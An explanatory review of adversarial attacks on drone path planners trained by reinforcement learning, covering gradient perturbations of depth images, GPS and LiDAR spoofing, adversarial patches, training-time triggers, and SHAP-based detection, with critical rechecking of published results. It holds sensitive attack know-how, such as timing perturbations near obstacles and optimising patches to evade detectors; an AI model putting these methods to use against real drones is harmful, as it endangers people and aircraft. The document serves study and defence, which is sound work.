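# Adversarial attacks on drone path planners trained by reinforcement learning

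## How a learned drone planner works and where an attacker can reach it

A drone that flies without a remote pilot needs a path planner, software that repeatedly decides during a flight where the drone goes next. A classical planner uses a hand-written search or optimisation algorithm to compute a path from a map. A learned planner instead uses a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that maps what the drone observes to its next action. The policy is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. According to Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, learned planners attract interest mainly because they can avoid obstacles without being given a map.

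A small, deliberately chosen change to a neural network's input, called an adversarial perturbation, can change its output a great deal. Researchers first found this in image classifiers. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), an early survey, dates the work on reinforcement learning to two reports from early 2017. One was by Behzadan and Munir. The other, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), attacked policies that play Atari games. A drone can hit things, and an attacker has more ways to interfere with it than with a video game.

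### One control step

*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) describes a simulated quadcopter in enough detail to follow one pass through the loop. A LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, returns a cloud of points around the aircraft. Software projects the cloud onto a flat depth image and fills the gaps by interpolation. Each pixel holds a distance, scaled from 0 at 0 metres to 1 at 100 metres.

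The drone also needs its own position, and no single sensor gives that reliably. A state estimator combines several sensors into one estimate of position, speed and attitude. In the design that Jung and colleagues study, this is the extended Kalman filter of PX4, a widely used autopilot. The filter works in two moves. It predicts the next state from a model of how the drone flies, and then it corrects the prediction by a fraction of the gap between the sensor reading and the reading it expected:

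new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − expected reading)

The factor K sets how much weight the reading gets. If the gap between the reading and the predicted value is too large, PX4 ignores the reading, and it treats a long run of ignored readings as a sign of a fault or of spoofing (a false signal that the receiver accepts as real). PX4 accepts smaller gaps because real sensors routinely make small errors.

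From the estimated position and heading, software computes the distance to the goal and its bearing relative to the drone's nose. The depth image, distance and bearing make up the observation. In Hickling and colleagues' planner, the policy turns the observation into two numbers between −1.5 and 1.5. One sets the forward speed, and the other, multiplied by 30, sets the turn rate, up to 45 degrees per second in either direction. The decision takes about 0.05 seconds. A flight controller then converts the commands into motor speeds, the drone moves, and the loop starts again.

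At no point does the policy receive the true position of the drone or of the obstacles. It receives a reconstruction of both.

### What the training produces

Researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, and transition probabilities P that give the chance of each next state after an action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In Hickling and colleagues' version, the drone earns 5 points for reaching the goal and loses 2 for crashing, with bonuses at checkpoints and a small reward for progress in between.

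Training aims at the discounted return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the 5 points for a goal 100 steps away are worth about 1.8 now. Discounting leads a policy to plan, because a turn that earns no immediate reward can still raise the return if it opens the way to the goal.

A drone has access only to an observation of the state. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, therefore uses a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. Training adapts the policy to the observation errors that occur in the simulator. The return does not reward good behaviour under errors that an adversary chooses, unless the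 designers include an adversary in training.

Most drone planners in this literature learn by an actor-critic method, which trains two networks: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates Q(s, a), the return expected after taking action a in state s. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times its own estimate for the following state, and adjusts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Because the actor is trained on the critic's estimates, an error planted in the critic during training can persist in the actor's weights, even though only the actor is used after training.

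Three algorithms recur:

- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is an actor-critic method for continuous commands that learns from a stored memory of past steps.
- TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) adds a second critic, trusts the lower of the two estimates, and updates the actor less often.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a policy that outputs probabilities over actions, and draws several limited updates from each batch of experience.

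### The common network design

Jung and colleagues find that recent drone planners share one basic network design. Convolutional layers slide small filters over the depth image to pick out features such as edges. The network then combines these features with the distance and bearing to the goal, and a few further layers turn the combined list into a command. The goal data is added late because two numbers would have little influence alongside every pixel in the image. In Hickling and colleagues' planner, the image layers first reduce the depth image from 163,840 values to 48.

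The distance and bearing to the goal may have too much influence on the planner's commands. Jung and colleagues point out that the same layers handle both reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, so a different distance or bearing can produce a different command even when the obstacle ahead is identical. Distance and bearing come from the position estimate, which an outsider can influence by radio, whereas an outsider can hardly alter individual pixels of a depth image. The network's architecture shows where to look for weaknesses, but their severity depends on the weights that a particular training run produces.

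A* (pronounced "A star") is the classical planner usually compared with learned ones. It divides a map into cells or points and searches outwards from the start. For each candidate n, it adds the cost g(n) of the path so far to an estimate h(n) of the remaining cost, often the straight-line distance to the goal. It then extends the candidate with the lowest sum, f(n) = g(n) + h(n). If one cell lies 4 metres along a path with 6 metres left in a straight line, and another lies 5 metres along with 3 metres left, the sums are 10 and 8, so A* extends the path through the second cell. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, A* returns a lowest-cost path on that map, which a trained network can't guarantee. But if the map is missing a wall or the drone's position is false, A* plans a route that is optimal for the wrong surroundings. Unlike a trained network, it has no learned weights through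 which thousands of tiny input changes could add up.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe for such changes, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the input and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the right one. The gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each of those rates is positive or negative, so every input value moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that makes the output worse. A policy has no correct label to measure the loss against, as a classifier does, so Huang and colleagues treated the action that the policy already rated highest as the correct one.

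Consider a planner with two inputs, where x₁ is the free distance on the left and x₂ the free distance on the right, both scaled from 0 to 1. Its turn command is y = 3x₁ − 2x₂, and a positive value means left. With x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.6, the command is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, a left turn. An attacker who wants a right turn sets L = −y. The gradient is (−3, 2) and its sign is (−1, +1). With ε = 0.1, the altered input is (0.4, 0.7) and the command becomes 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, a right turn. The command has moved by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.1 × (3 + 2). If ordinary error had instead raised both readings by 0.1, the two effects would have partly cancelled and the command would have moved by only 0.1.

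With n inputs and weights of average size m, the shift is εmn. It grows with n even though the change to each input stays the same size. For a linear planner with 163,840 inputs and an average weight of 0.0016, a change of 1/255 per pixel (one brightness step in an 8-bit image) would move the output by about 1, a third of the range from −1.5 to 1.5.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are linear enough to be vulnerable, since designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. Their attack supports the argument, as it raised one image classifier's error rate to about 87% with ε = 0.1. Huang and colleagues then tried the method on policies for four Atari games, trained with three algorithms. In many cases ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. A change of 0.001 is smaller than one step of an 8-bit image and disappears when software rounds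 the picture, so an attacker can deliver it by writing numbers directly into the network's input but not by altering the scene in front of an 8-bit camera.

FGSM takes one step along a gradient that is accurate only near the starting point. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated it in small steps of size α, with a fresh gradient each time, and called this the basic iterative method (BIM):

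xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇L))

The clip operation moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is close to the same procedure. After each step, it projects the result back into the permitted region, which amounts to clipping when the limit applies to each pixel separately. It usually starts from random points within the region, so that the result does not depend on one unlucky start. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats it as the standard test for a defence. The argument rests on experiments with image classifiers rather than a proof, and a defence that survives PGD may still fail against another kind of attack.

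Unlike a classifier's mistake, a single wrong command from a policy often does no harm, because the next command corrects it. An attacker therefore needs to either sustain the attack or time it well. Behzadan and Munir describe work by Lin and colleagues, who altered only the video-game frames where the gap between the policy's best and worst action was large. Perturbing a quarter of the frames did as much damage as perturbing all of them.

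### What the attacker knows

All the methods above need the network's weights to compute the gradient. An attack that uses the target's own weights is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack the weights are unknown, so the attacker usually trains a substitute network on the same task, computes the perturbation on the substitute, and applies it to the target. Perturbations often transfer between networks. Behzadan and Munir report that more than 70% of theirs transferred between two game-playing policies. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations worked best when the attacker had the weights, less well when the attacker knew only the training algorithm and network design, and worst when the attacker did not know the algorithm, though even then they lowered the score considerably in most games.

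Both experiments gave the attacker the training environment. For a drone, that would mean a copy of the simulator and probably the reward function, which a manufacturer has little reason to publish. Black-box results from games are therefore a generous estimate of what a stranger could do to a commercial drone. The gap between the attackers in these experiments and a stranger may be narrowing. Wu and colleagues describe a method by Yamabe and colleagues that steered simulated robot arms and cars without access to the victim's policy. An attacker who watches a system's inputs and outputs for long enough can also estimate its weights, which turns a black-box problem into a white-box one.

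### Five points of entry

The general surveys sort attacks by the part of the learning algorithm they target. Behzadan and Munir covered the environment, sensors, reward signal, experience memory and actuators. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) groups attacks by state, action, model and reward. Wu and colleagues use the same four categories and find that most published attacks target the state, and relatively few target rewards or actions. For a drone, it is more useful to sort attacks by what an adversary can physically or electronically reach, which gives a slightly different list.

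Sensor data is the most studied point of attack, and the access an attacker needs depends on the method. An attacker who perturbs the depth image with FGSM or BIM, as Hickling and colleagues did, must be able to alter the data between the sensor and the network and, in the white-box case, must also know the network's weights. An attacker who spoofs satellite positioning controls only a signal from outside the aircraft, but still has to know roughly where the drone is, keep the position error small enough for the state estimator to accept, and predict how the policy will respond. Jung and colleagues assume that the attacker can work out what the depth sensor measures from the drone's position and heading, which is reasonable in a mapped street but much less so in a forest.

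When drones share airspace or divide a task, the planner's observation includes messages from other aircraft. An attacker must get false messages accepted, either as an outsider on an open channel or through a participant they control, and must know the format well enough to make them plausible. Access to the planner's weights helps the attacker choose the most harmful message but is not essential. If nothing ties an identity to a physical aircraft, one participant can pose as several, which is called a Sybil attack. The messages are hard to check because a drone typically relies on them for information its own sensors cannot gather.

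An attack on training data happens long before the flight. The attacker needs access to the simulator, the stored experience or the reward signal, or must be one of the parties training a shared policy. Behzadan and Munir note that if the reward depends on a measured position, false positioning signals during training can teach the wrong route. They add that such tampering is hard to spot because the data in reinforcement learning shift anyway as the policy explores, whereas ordinary machine learning uses a fixed data set, where a shift is suspicious. Wu and colleagues describe MARNet, an attack on teams of cooperating agents that plants a trigger during training. The team performs badly once a few members observe the trigger but normally until then, so it would pass ordinary acceptance tests.

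The policy's commands travel through software, and sometimes over a link, to the flight controller. To change them, an attacker must already have access to the aircraft's computer or that link, which is difficult, but needs to know almost nothing about the neural network. The policy's observations remain accurate, so the next one shows that the drone has gone the wrong way, and the policy can steer back as long as the interference is weaker than the correction. If the drone keeps learning in service, the mismatch between the chosen and executed actions also corrupts the experience it learns from. Less has been published on these attacks, but work continues, and *ASGARD* (2026) proposes a guard on a drone's action space.

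An attacker can try to influence a drone's planner by placing objects in its surroundings. Behzadan and Munir showed that an adversary who rearranges obstacles on a road, step by step, can steer the path of a simulated car controlled by a reinforcement learning policy. The adversary needs no access to the car's electronics, but does need some ability to predict the policy's reactions. Printed patterns are another route. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still misled an image classifier. They pointed the camera roughly straight at the page, in normal indoor light, whereas a drone approaching at speed sees a surface from changing distances and angles. A LiDAR that measures only distance does not detect such printed patterns.

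### Hostile surroundings and false information

Obstacles, air defences and jammers (transmitters that overwhelm a radio link or receiver with noise) make a flight dangerous without necessarily deceiving the planner. In terms of the Markov decision process, an attack on information leaves the state s unchanged but makes the observation o differ from it. In a hostile environment, the adversary changes the state itself or the transition probabilities, and the observation reflects the change correctly. False information could not harm a planner with perfect knowledge of the world, but a hostile drone could still harm it by blocking its path.

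False observations and real interceptors call for different defenses. A detector that compares one sensor with another can expose a false position, but it won't flag an interceptor that the sensors report accurately. The planner needs better tactics to deal with an interceptor, and more training in hostile surroundings may supply them. More training is less certain to help against false observations. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of decision processes in which an adversary chooses the observation for each state, where a policy that is best from every starting state may not exist.

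Published classifications often blur this line. Wu and colleagues, for example, group changed transition rules, altered rewards and noise in the observations under manipulation of the environment. Some attacks do fall on both sides of the line. A jammer that blocks satellite positioning is a physical hazard that a planner can learn to fly around, but it also removes information without adding any that is false. A printed pattern is a physical object that the camera records accurately, and the error arises only inside the network.

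## Altered depth images that turn a drone off its course

Hickling and colleagues tested how far an attacker can turn a drone by altering the depth images that its planner receives. They describe their attack as the first adversarial attack on a drone controlled by deep reinforcement learning. Their quadcopter was simulated in AirSim, which models a drone's flight and renders its surroundings. The drone has to get past obstacles to one of two goals, each 20 metres ahead of the start and 5 metres off the centre line. The simulator picks the goal at random for each run, so the policy can't succeed by memorising one route.

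The researchers trained the policy with DDPG, replaying the most instructive past steps more often. They also added a hand-written layer that steers the drone away from obstacles, which makes their main result harder to interpret.

### The potential field

An artificial potential field treats the goal as if it attracted the drone and the obstacles as if they repelled it. Hickling and colleagues turned these forces into commands and added them to the network's output:

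command = policy output + pull towards the goal + push away from obstacles

The pull changes both speed and turn rate. The push changes only the turn rate, always away from the obstacle. For an obstacle less than 3 metres away (the paper's equation has 3 metres, its text 5), the size of the push is

push = 3 − 3·tan(θ/2)

where θ is the angle between the drone's nose and the obstacle, from 0 to 90 degrees. An obstacle almost dead ahead produces a push of 3, and one directly to the side produces none. The network's own turn command never exceeds 1.5. So for any obstacle within about 53 degrees of the nose, the push outweighs the strongest command that the network can give in the opposite direction.

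The field works only if the positions of the obstacles are known. In the simulation they came from the course layout, but Hickling and colleagues accept that a vision system would have to find them in an unfamiliar place. With the field, training took 24,012 steps instead of 27,456, and the drone completed 97% of its runs on a separate validation course, compared with 80% without it.

### The fall in completed runs

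The attack was white-box and used the basic iterative method (BIM). In each run, it began at a random moment and altered the depth images for five time steps in a row. The drone completed the course only 35% of the time under this attack.

The paper's abstract compares this 35% with the 97%, a fall of 62 percentage points. But Hickling and colleagues had switched off the potential field in the attacked runs, and without the field the drone completed only 80% of its runs even when nobody attacked it. The attack therefore accounts for 45 points of the fall, from 80% to 35%, and removing the field accounts for the other 17. The paper's conclusion gives the reduction as 56%, which matches the relative fall from 80% to 35%.

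Hickling and colleagues switched the field off to represent a drone that can't identify obstacles while under attack. That is reasonable if the field gets obstacle positions from the same altered images, but in their simulation it didn't. A real drone that located obstacles with a second sensor would still have a working field during the attack. They report no attacked runs with the field on. The field would probably have prevented many of the collisions, given how strongly it can override the network.

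Even 80% may be too high a baseline. The paper lists that figure for a planner trained without the field, whereas the attacked planner appears to have trained with the field and then flown without it. A policy trained with the field guiding it near obstacles may do worse than 80% once the field is removed. The paper also reports no run with random noise of the same size, so its results don't separate the effect of a chosen perturbation from the effect of any disturbance.

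### Deflection at different distances

In a second test, Hickling and colleagues measured how much the attack changed the commanded turn rate in single decisions. They placed the drone at five distances from an obstacle, with the goal at seven bearings from −30 to 30 degrees. The attack used 20 iterations with ε = 1, which apparently means one brightness step.

| Distance to obstacle | Change in turn rate |
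|---|---|
| 1 m | None |
| 1.5 m | None at bearings of −30° and −20°, otherwise 61.5 to 63.0°/s |
| 2 m | 52.8 to 53.4°/s |
| 2.5 m | 26.7 to 32.4°/s |
| 3 m | 21.0 to 26.4°/s |

The turn rate never exceeds 45 degrees per second in either direction, so any change of more than 45 degrees per second reverses the turn. At 2 metres, and in most cases at 1.5 metres, a drone that had begun to pass the obstacle on one side would start turning the other way. Hickling and colleagues suggest that the effect grows at close range because the planner turns harder there, which gives the attack a larger turn to alter.

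At 3 metres the deflection is about 25 degrees per second, below the 30 degrees per second that Hickling and colleagues set as the threshold for a successful attack. They also write that five iterations were enough to bring every non-zero case above that threshold, which is hard to reconcile with their measurement at 3 metres after 20 iterations.

At 1 metre the attack had no effect at any strength. They attribute this to the obstacle filling the image, which leaves no edges for the attack to exploit. Another possibility, which they don't test, is that the turn command is already at its limit. The gradient there can be close to zero, leaving a gradient attack such as BIM with no direction to follow. If that is the cause, an attack that doesn't use gradients might still work at 1 metre.

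### Why the success rate levels off

Hickling and colleagues also varied ε and the number of iterations and measured how often the attack changed the turn rate by at least 30 degrees per second. Going from one iteration to 10 or 20 raised this success rate by 15 to 18%. The rate peaked at ε = 5, where the distortion is already noticeable, and fell for larger values. The paper gives the maximum as 61.1% in one place and 68% in another, but 61.1% is probably correct because a later passage uses 61%.

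Attacks on image classifiers often have success rates close to 100%. The attack on the planner succeeds less often, partly because it doesn't change two of the planner's inputs, the distance and bearing to the goal. The policy has learned to bring the bearing back to zero, so if the goal lies far to one side, an attack has to overcome that correction to turn the drone further away.

The way success is measured also limits the success rate. A badly degraded image can leave a classifier without a confident answer, but a policy always outputs some command, which may happen to be close to the original. The output range is 3 units wide, and an attack must move the command by at least 1. If the original command is 0, a third of the possible commands are far enough away to count as successes, and if it is 1.5, two thirds are. Between a third and two thirds of attacks would therefore count as successful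 against a planner that issued random commands. At small ε the image still carries most of its information, so deflections there are better evidence that the attack is steering the drone than deflections at large ε.

The attack on the full course lasted five steps because the policy can usually recover from a single altered frame. It began at random times, so it must often have fallen in open space, where the planner has no turn to reverse. An attacker who waited until the drone was about 2 metres from an obstacle could probably reduce the completion rate to below 35%.

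### From edited pixels to physical interference

The attack alters the depth image after software has produced it from the LiDAR readings. On a real drone, an attacker would need access to that software and to the network's weights, and would have to finish 20 gradient calculations before each decision. Anyone with that much access could send false commands to the flight controller instead. The experiment measures how sensitive the planner is, but it is weak evidence of a practical threat. Hickling and colleagues also expect real-world attacks to be harder to create.

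A change to a depth image that the eye misses is not necessarily a small change in distance. The image spreads 100 metres over 255 brightness steps, so one step equals 39 centimetres. The paper's formula for BIM also has no clipping to limit the total change. If the software followed the formula exactly, 20 iterations could change a pixel's depth by nearly 8 metres.

An attacker outside the aircraft can interfere with LiDAR only more crudely. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports tests in which lasers overwrote the LiDAR readings of ground vehicles, causing errors of more than 4.2 metres in their position estimates. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to streets and interiors rich in features, where earlier versions often failed. It also proposes a defence that compares the LiDAR position with one computed from inertial sensors, which a laser doesn't affect. *Seeing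 is Deceiving* (2025) describes how mirrors, which need no electronics, can add phantom obstacles to a road vehicle's LiDAR view or hide real ones. These attacks targeted localisation and obstacle detection in ground vehicles, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

Many drones measure depth with a stereo camera instead. Software finds the same point in the left and right images and computes its distance as

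z = f·b / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the gap between the lenses and d is the shift of the point between the images. With f = 700 and b = 0.1 metres, a shift of 10 pixels means 7 metres and a shift of 140 pixels means half a metre. In *DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021), two projectors put bright spots into the two images, and the software wrongly matched the spots as one object. A flying DJI drone registered an obstacle half a metre away when the projectors were 7 metres off, in daylight. The false obstacles could stop the drone or make it drift. The attackers needed no knowledge of the drone's software, but their target was stereo matching on a drone with a human pilot, so the result says nothing directly about learned planners.

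Similar attacks can fool neural networks that estimate depth from a single camera. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected light onto objects and made parts of them disappear from the estimated scene. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a small scratch on the lens or its cover changes an object's estimated distance. Neither study tested how a planner would respond to the altered depth estimates.

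### Printed patterns against drones that follow people

Two groups have tested printed patterns against drones that follow a person. They attacked networks that had learned from example images to locate a person, and ordinary control software turned the networks' output into movement.

Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, proposed mounting the pattern on a second drone, which can carry it anywhere in the victim's view. They attacked PULP-Frontnet, a published network that estimates a person's position and heading from a small greyscale image. With access to its weights, they optimised the pattern and its placement together so that the network would estimate the person's position to be wherever the attacker chose. The paper tested the method only on stored images.

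*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) tested the attack in actual flights. The goal was to make the victim fly along a curve about a metre wide. The victim's average distance from that curve was 0.57 metres when it followed a person with no attacker present, 0.47 metres with only the attacking drone present, and 0.34 metres with both. These gains are modest, since each average has a standard deviation of more than 0.2 metres. The person also contributed to the lowest error by distracting the victim in the second half of the flight and happening to walk a path that brought it closer to the curve. The printed board caused so much drag that the attacking drone couldn't fly fast. The pattern clearly disturbed the victim, but it didn't achieve the "full control" that the paper claims as its aim.

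In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on an umbrella. A tracking drone draws a box around the person it follows and keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. The pattern makes the box shrink, so the drone flies closer, as it would if the person were walking away. The best patterns designed with full knowledge of the tracking network brought the drone within half a metre in every trial, but an experimenter moved the drone along the ground by hand in those trials.

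They then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing what software the drones ran. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%, but never crashed. The other two, which are lighter and follow at about 2 metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. Only one of the umbrellas worked on all three drones, and its pattern looks somewhat like a standing person.

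Detectors that check for inconsistent tracking did poorly. PercepGuard, which checks whether the box moves as a pedestrian's would, flagged 60.7% of attacks at first, but only 2.8% after Xie and colleagues optimised the pattern to evade it. A second detector, VOGUES, still flagged 52.4% of the optimised attacks, but it also flagged 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas.

### Tests on policies trained by reinforcement learning

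The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) describes research on attacks against navigating agents as relatively limited. Existing attacks on those trained by reinforcement learning are mostly digital, like the one by Hickling and colleagues. *AdvNav* (2026) mentions an earlier method, Consistent Attack, that applies one perturbation throughout a route and degrades the performance of agents trained with PPO. Printed patches disrupted real robot arms in *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), but an arm at a workbench probably has a steadier view of a patch than a moving drone would.

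A drone policy can also fail without any adversary. In *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements*, Sawant, Zanatta and colleagues (2026) blanked out random squares covering half of each depth image. In a simulated room with five obstacles, the success rate of a policy trained only on clean images fell from 94% to 0.14%. About a third of the runs ended in a crash, and in the rest the drone ran out of time. BIM alters an image far less than this, but the result shows why it matters that the Hickling experiment had no noise test.

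Sawant and colleagues then used PPO to train a second policy on damaged depth images, along with a greyscale camera image. It succeeded in 78% of the damaged runs, but its success rate on clean images fell to 85%. With 20 obstacles, its success rate under damage dropped to 33%. They also flew this policy seven times in a real corridor with the depth camera's infrared projector off, which degraded an average of 25 to 30% of the depth pixels. It reached the goal every time, but they didn't fly the unprotected policy for comparison. The greyscale image, which is the one a printed pattern would alter, stayed clean in all of these tests.

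## Detecting altered images from explanations of the planner's decisions

Hickling and colleagues were mainly interested in detecting their attack, and built two detectors, programs that check whether someone has tampered with the planner's input. An attacked depth image looks almost the same as a clean one, so the detectors analyze how much each part of the image contributed to the planner's turn command.

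### Shapley values

The measure of contribution comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide the result of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the planner's inputs and the result is its command. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out input i. The term f(S) is the command given only the inputs in S, and the last bracket is the change in the command when input i is added to S. The factorials give equal weight to every order in which the inputs could be added.

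A planner might have two inputs, the depth image and the bearing to the goal, and output a command that is positive for a right turn. In this example, the command is 0.1 with neither input, 0.9 with only the image, −0.3 with only the bearing, and 0.7 with both. Adding the image first changes the command by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and adding it after the bearing changes the command by 0.7 − (−0.3) = 1.0. The image's Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0.9. The bearing changes the command by −0.4 if added first and −0.2 if added second, so its Shapley value is −0.3. The obstacle in the image pushes the drone to the right, and the goal pulls it less strongly to the left.

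The two values add up to 0.6, which is the command of 0.7 minus the starting value of 0.1 that the planner gives without any input. Shapley values add up this way for any number of inputs, so if the starting value stays fixed, an attack that changes the command must also change at least one Shapley value.

### The DeepSHAP approximation

An exact calculation needs a command for every subset of the inputs, and 48 inputs have about 280 trillion subsets. A trained network also can't run with an input missing. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a family of approximations. Hickling and colleagues used DeepSHAP, the version for neural networks.

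DeepSHAP compares the real input with reference inputs taken from ordinary states. It runs the network on both and records how far each neuron's input and output move from their reference values. Dividing one change by the other gives a multiplier:

m = Δy / Δx

Many neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If such a neuron's input is −1 in the reference state and 3 in the real one, the input rises by 4 and the output by 3, so the multiplier m is 0.75. The gradient at 3 is 1, because it doesn't reflect the flat stretch below zero. DeepSHAP multiplies these multipliers back through the layers, starting from the command, much as the chain rule does with gradients. An input's overall multiplier times its change from the reference approximates its Shapley value.

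The SHAP values depend on the choice of reference states. Hickling and colleagues used 30 reference states for their first detector. On one run through the course, the sum of the SHAP values followed the actual turn command with a small constant offset to the left. The researchers interpreted this offset as the planner's natural tendency to turn left, but it may partly reflect the choice of reference states, since it is the average command in those states.

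### Why an attack should change the explanation

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used SHAP values to detect attacks on image classifiers. They started from a distinction by Ilyas and colleagues between robust features, such as a car's wheels, and non-robust features, which are faint patterns that predict the label well but that people don't notice. A small perturbation can change the non-robust features while leaving the robust ones mostly intact, so the classifier's output should depend on an unusual mixture of features.

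In one example, an attack caused a picture of a car to be classified as a cat. Some neurons contributed to the decision as they do for cars, and others as they do for cats. The detector reached an AUC of about 97%, meaning it rated a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one about 97% of the time.

In a depth image, the largest SHAP values should lie along the edges of an obstacle. When a column stood in the drone's way, the pixels on the column's right side supported a right turn and those on its left side a left turn. Hickling and colleagues expected an attack to shift importance from these edges to scattered noise. They excluded the SHAP values for distance and bearing from the detectors' input because the attack alters only the image.

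Attacks on a planner are harder to detect than attacks on a classifier. A classifier's explanations for clean pictures of cats are similar, so the explanation for an attacked picture stands out. A planner's explanations change constantly as the drone moves, even without an attack. Hickling and colleagues first tried a plain fully connected network, the type Fidel and colleagues had used, but its accuracy was only 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

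### Two detectors

Their convolutional detector receives SHAP images computed from the last five depth images, with positive and negative values in different colours. It outputs a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as an alarm. They trained it on 4,000 states and tested it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked states from the validation course. Its accuracy was 97% on the training data, 90% on validation data and 80% in the final test, so it had probably learned some peculiarities of its training data.

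The detector is also far too slow. The timing table lists 13.33 seconds per step for the SHAP values, while the text gives 20.8 to 21.1 seconds. Hickling and colleagues concede that at 21 seconds, the detector could check only one state in an entire run.

Most of that time goes into computing more than 300,000 SHAP values. Instead, they cut the planner's network just after the layer that condenses the image into 48 numbers, and computed SHAP values only for those numbers, treating them as inputs to the rest of the network. A single set of 48 values contains little information, so they stacked the sets from ten consecutive steps. They then used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries information along a sequence, to look for sudden changes.

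The LSTM was trained on 15,000 clean and 15,000 attacked samples. Its accuracy was 90% in the final test and 91% on validation data, which is the figure given in the abstract. Computing the SHAP values takes 0.019 seconds and running the LSTM takes 0.001 seconds. The planner takes another 0.056 seconds, so a full step takes 0.076 seconds.

Hickling and colleagues suggest that the convolutional detector missed attacks that barely changed the command, since at most 61% of attacks changed it enough to count as successful. This explanation fits the detector's score, because catching exactly those 61% with no false alarms would give about 80%. But the LSTM scored 90%, so it must have caught at least 80% of the attacked samples. At least some of the weaker attacks must therefore leave a detectable trace.

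The experiment doesn't show that detection requires the explanations. Hickling and colleagues don't report a detector trained on the depth images, or on the 48 numbers instead of their SHAP values. An LSTM trained on the 48 numbers might do as well and would save most of the extra computing time.

### What 90% accuracy means in flight

Half of the test samples were attacked. Attacks on a real drone would be rare, so most alarms would be false even if the detector worked as well as it did in the test.

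Suppose the detector misses 10% of attacked steps and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean ones, and that an attacker alters one step in a thousand. Out of 100,000 steps, 100 are attacked and 99,900 are clean. The detector raises 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones:

90 / (90 + 9,990) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At 0.076 seconds per step, the drone makes about 13 decisions a second and raises about 1.3 false alarms a second. The simulated drone probably decided less often, because its training runs averaged only 16 steps. Even at one decision a second, it would raise a false alarm every ten seconds.

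The equal split of errors is an assumption, because Hickling and colleagues counted false positives and false negatives separately but published only the combined accuracy. A detector that missed 20% of attacks and never raised a false alarm would also score 90%. Raising the alarm threshold above 0.5 would make their detector raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. If it still caught 90% of attacks, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real.

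A designer could also wait for several alarms before reacting. If errors were independent, requiring three alarms in five steps would cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 0.9%, which is still about one false alarm every nine seconds at 13 decisions a second. Requiring five in a row would cut false alarms to one in 100,000 steps, or about one in two hours, but would catch only 59% of attacks that lasted exactly five steps. Such an attack, like the one in Hickling and colleagues' flight test, would be over by the fifth alarm.

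The errors are not independent, however, because each ten-step window shares nine steps with the one before. An unusual stretch of clean flight can therefore set off several false alarms in a row. The drone would experience fewer separate incidents than calculated, but voting would also remove fewer of them. Five windows with no steps in common would take 50 steps, or almost four seconds.

### Detection from predictions and patterns of action

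Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a second network to predict the current video-game frame from earlier frames and actions. The policy processes the observed and predicted frames, and the detector raises an alarm if the resulting action probabilities differ by more than a threshold. The method needs no examples of attacks for training because it relies on the attacker designing the perturbation to fool the policy and not the predictor.

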